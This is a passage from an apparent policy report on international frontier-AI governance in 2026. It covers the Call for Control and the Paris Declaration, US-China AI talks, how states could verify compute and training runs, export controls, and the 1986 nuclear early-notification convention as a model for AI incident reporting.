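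Reports disagree about how many countries signed. The launch list has 22 names, including both the president and prime minister of Finland and the president of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Finnish-language announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries.

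A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that 21 countries and the Commission had signed. Either another country had joined or the count included Finland twice. The list stayed open, and about 30 countries had signed by 2 November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were among the countries missing at the launch.

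### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a longer text, which some governments call the Paris Call and others the Paris Declaration. About 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, although the United States did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either.

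The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Canadian list includes ten companies, and the Dutch list includes all of them except Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are on both. Singapore, which signed the Call and has close ties to both the United States and China, is on neither list.

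The wording also differs. The Canadian version describes progress on transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The Dutch version and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add "verification" to that list. The Canadian page may reproduce an earlier draft, but a government that wanted to avoid verification could cite it.

| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
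|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | None |
| Disclosure by companies | Transparent safety protocols | Model capabilities, limitations and known risks |
| Incident reports | Governments should share reports of serious incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information |
| Tripwire: trigger | Unspecified capability thresholds | None |
| Tripwire: response | States meet | Developers must be able to shut down models they control |
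| Penalty or means of enforcement | None | None |

The developers' promise to disclose risks is the firmest part of the Declaration. They also promised shutdown mechanisms that work during training and internal use, which goes further than the American state laws. But the text does not specify when a developer must use these mechanisms. The promise applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it would not cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

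The Declaration defines incidents broadly but makes only a weak commitment on them. Its definition includes "precursor signals of serious harm", so it could cover the theft of a model's weights before anyone is hurt. The signatories agreed only that sharing information about incidents is valuable and that they would explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the text was too weak and set no shared limits on risk.

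A smaller agreement followed on 12 November. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart plan to share methods for testing models. The statement expressly creates no rights or obligations. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the two countries intend to set out the details in a later memorandum.

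Governments have previously promised more than a common minimum and not delivered it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 27 countries and the EU agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to set red lines on AI risk. They aimed to have proposals ready by the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. That summit, in February 2025, produced a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, with no thresholds. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists China among the 64 signatories, while the United States and Britain did not sign.

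The United States had signed in Seoul under President Biden, and Britain signed again in Paris in 2026. A leader's signature therefore does little to assure others of what the same country will do two years later. Duties in national law last longer, because a new government has to persuade a legislature to repeal them.

### Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has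 a new front* (2026).

Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) points out that the written statements released after the talks did not mention this agreement. When Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their written accounts. Without a shared text, each side can later deny that it agreed to anything specific.

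The incident channel is the closest the two governments have come to any part of the Venice minimum. To make it work, they would have to agree which incidents to report and how quickly, and answer each other's calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to both countries, and scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Governments use it to discuss civilian AI, and its chairs summarize the discussion. It cannot impose duties, but it gives countries without frontier developers a place to comment on rules that would affect them.

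### How reliable the checks must be

A state will keep an agreement only if it expects to lose by cheating, which depends on how likely its rival is to notice. In the earlier example of two rival states, each gains 0.2 a year if both comply. A state that cheats while the other complies gets 0.6, and both get 0 if the agreement collapses.

Suppose each state values next year's gains at 90% of this year's. Complying for good is then worth:

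0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 2

Now suppose that a state cheats every year, and that its rival has a probability *p* of discovering this each year and abandoning the agreement. Cheating is worth:

0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × (1 − *p*))

This falls below 2 when *p* is above about 22%. In this example, a check that catches only one cheat in four each year is still good enough.

The result changes if cheating can bring a lasting advantage. If one year of cheating were worth 3 instead of 0.6, a state would gain by cheating even if its rival was certain to discover it at the end of the year. A false entry in a register is unlikely to bring such a large gain, but secretly continuing to develop a model after a tripwire should have halted the work might, particularly if the model can speed up AI research. A common tripwire therefore needs checks that detect cheating quickly as well as reliably.

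### What one state can check about another

| Claim to check | What a foreign government can do now | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| "We have declared every large training run" | Compare the declarations with published models and known data centres | Runs for models that stay inside a company |
| "We have this many chips, in these places" | Use satellite images, electricity data and sales records | Smuggled chips and those inside buildings with other uses |
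| "This model failed the dangerous test" | Repeat the test if the model is available | Unreleased models, and abilities that the test did not bring out |
| "We have reported every serious incident" | Ask victims, and look for signs of attacks on its own networks | Incidents that stay inside a company |

Data centres are the easiest of these to find, but it is hard to tell from the building what its chips are doing. Suppose a country declares a site with 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second and running at half that speed on average. The site might draw 150 megawatts, about as much as 120,000 American homes, and its power lines and cooling equipment would be visible from space. In a year it could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations.

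At a site with about 100,000 chips, a secret training run of 10^26 FLOP would need only about 6% of the computing capacity. To rule one out, inspectors would have to account for more than 94% of the site's work, most of which might be running models for customers. At a site with a million chips, the secret run would take about 0.6% of capacity, and ordinary errors in the records could hide it.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check the fingerprints against the developer's account of the training run. They would not have to watch every calculation, but they would need to know where the chips were and trust that nobody had tampered with them.

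Trust in foreign chips is scarce. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any. A Chinese official who suspects a hidden back door will not welcome an American chip that openly reports on its user, and an American official would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

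American testers can check test results on Chinese models more easily than Chinese testers can check results on American ones. The best Chinese models tend to have open weights, so American testers can download them, remove the safeguards and run any test they like. Chinese testers cannot download the leading American models, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. A fair agreement would need another way for Chinese officials to test the American models, such as a secure laboratory in a third country.

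Even American allies cannot count on access to American models. In June 2026 the European AI Forum, an advocacy group, issued a press release, *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call*, protesting against a US directive to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in July, so official testers can still get access where relations are close. A government with weaker ties to the US might have to take American test results on trust.

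Test tasks are hard to share between countries because they need to be kept secret, and questions about biological weapons could reveal dangerous information. Countries could begin by comparing methods on harmless tasks. The Paris signatories wanted an existing network of government testing bodies to make results more comparable. Doing so does not require anyone to hand over the most sensitive questions.

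### Access to markets

A country can reward compliance by letting complying companies sell to its people. *Mutual recognition* makes this cheaper because one country accepts another's checks instead of repeating them. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, for example, a country recognises another's certificates for aircraft and pilots if the rules behind them meet a common minimum.

The United States also checks whether other countries' aviation authorities meet the international standards. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico's did not and lowered its rating. Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Because the airlines wanted new routes, Mexico changed its aviation law without an international court ordering it to, and it regained its rating in September 2023.

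A country that recognises another's safety checks depends on the competence and independence of the regulator responsible for them. Many countries relied on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing employees had done some of that work on the regulator's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and Europe followed a day later. The United States acted last, and Europe's regulator then insisted on its own review before letting the plane fly again. An AI agreement would need to give each country the same right to suspend recognition quickly when it has reason to doubt another's checks.

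The EU already uses market access to reach American developers. The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face break-in. A coalition of countries could extend this reach by requiring every company that sells to them to register its models and report incidents in a common format.

The incentive is much weaker for tripwires. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier examples, earns $3 billion a year in the coalition's countries. It would spend $20 million on forms and reports to keep that income. But if the coalition's tripwire required Larkfield to hold back Heron 4 everywhere, at a cost of $5 billion, the company might stop selling to the coalition for a year instead. People in those countries would lose access to the model, while a criminal elsewhere could still use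 it to attack them.

Conditions on market access do little to control open-weight models, since a developer can put a model online without selling anything. They also give the United States and China little leverage over each other, because their most advanced developers barely sell in each other's markets. But American and Chinese developers compete for customers in other countries. Kazakhstan, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates all signed the Call, and they could ask suppliers from both countries for the same documents.

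A powerful exporter can also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory against American companies. A small country acting alone might give in, which is one reason to set requirements jointly.

### Chips as leverage

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule closes a gap that let Chinese laboratories rent Nvidia chips abroad without importing them.

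The leverage could be large. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. In principle, the United States could offer licences to data centres whose Chinese customers registered their training runs and reported incidents. The data centres would already have much of the information needed to check the entries.

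In McKernon and colleagues' design, a register entry must name the cloud company that runs the model. This gives Chinese companies a reason not to disclose their models, because American officials who saw the entry would know which data centre to cut off. China would need a credible promise that nobody would use the register to enforce export controls, and the United States would be reluctant to give one.

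A threat also works only if compliance brings relief. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that Congress was considering tighter controls in early December. If the controls tighten whatever China does, its companies gain nothing by complying and have more reason to switch to Chinese chips. That switch would reduce both American leverage and what outsiders can learn from sales records.

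### The nuclear precedent

On 28 April 1986, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive contamination from Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government had not warned other countries and did not admit the accident until that evening. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The United States and the Soviet Union, still Cold War rivals, both signed it on the first day.

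The duties are few. After an accident that may spread radioactive material across a border and affect another country's safety, a state must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, exact place and nature of the accident, then send further details as they become available, such as the likely cause, the amount of material released and the weather. Each state must also name a contact who can be reached at any hour.

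The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident sets no safety standards for reactors, has no inspectors or fines, and makes reporting accidents with nuclear weapons optional. These limits made it easier for states to sign. The negotiators could also work quickly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject the year before. Governments that want a similar convention for AI after a disaster would benefit from having a draft ready now.

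Compliance depends heavily on other countries' monitoring instruments. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia runs a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no country has accepted responsibility. The convention gave other governments no way to force an answer. The levels in Europe were also too low to harm health, so the country responsible could argue that it never had a duty to report. California's definition of an incident leaves a similar gap for warning signs.

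An AI convention could copy the contacts, the quick first report and the later details, but AI incidents can be harder to detect than nuclear accidents. A radioactive cloud crosses borders and sets off alarms, whereas thieves can copy a model's weights without leaving any trace that a foreign government could find. A nuclear state usually knows where its reactors are, but a government may not know that one of its companies has lost control of an AI agent. A duty on states to report incidents would therefore work only if each state first required its companies to report to it.

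A rival would also learn little it could use as a weapon from news of a reactor accident, but it may learn a valuable secret from a report of an AI incident. As with the cryptographic findings, a state would need to be able to warn others first and withhold the method.

The nuclear convention is good evidence that rival states can agree to report incidents, but weaker evidence that they will report an embarrassing one when they think nobody can prove it happened. It is no evidence that they would accept tripwires, because it never requires a state to shut down a reactor.

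### A coalition or everyone

Together, the launch list for the Call and the Dutch list for the Declaration name 24 different countries. They include several of the world's largest economies but not the United States or China, where OpenAI, Anthropic and the leading Chinese developers are based. These 24 countries could set common rules for models sold in their markets without waiting for either.

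Registration and incident reporting are the obvious place to start, since states lose little by adopting them even if rivals stay out. Early members would also learn which forms and definitions work before asking others to adopt them. The Basel banking rules spread this way. About a dozen rich countries agreed on the first version, and more than a hundred eventually applied it, many because they wanted their banks to be accepted abroad.

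A coalition would know much less about models that American and Chinese companies use only internally. The American government could also tell its companies not to share sensitive information with foreign authorities. The National Security Agency's request to limit work on the cryptographic findings shows that governments can quickly start treating a safety problem as a national secret.

Some people want a coalition to build its own models as well. Uppsala University (2026) published a memo arguing that mid-sized economies, which it calls "AI bridge powers", could pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to develop competitive frontier models. It argues mainly that they would otherwise have to depend on foreign systems or fall behind. A coalition with its own frontier developer would have more technical knowledge and more bargaining power. But the developer would add a competitor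 to the race, and the coalition's members would be tempted to enforce the rules less strictly on a laboratory they had paid for.

Waiting for both the United States and China to join makes more sense for tripwires that require a developer to stop. If only the coalition's companies had to obey, the most capable models would be the least affected. A limited deal between the two countries could matter more than a strict one among everyone else, even if it at first covered only one type of event, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control. It could matter more even if the developer only had to shut the agent down and tell the other government.

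The two approaches can proceed together, as long as the coalition's rules do not look like terms that a bloc is imposing on outsiders. Members could invite American and Chinese officials to help write the incident definitions, and let either country join the reporting system without accepting the other rules. China is more likely to take part if the information goes to a neutral body than if it goes first to American allies.

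Britain has offered to bring the two sides together, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement while the country leads the G20. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that London plans to take international AI standards to the group in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, so it covers far more of frontier AI development than the signatories of the Call or the Declaration. But it works by consensus, so any member could reduce the text to general principles. A short agreement on incident contacts and first reports would have a better chance than a full set of duties, and countries that wanted registration and tripwires could still adopt them on their own.
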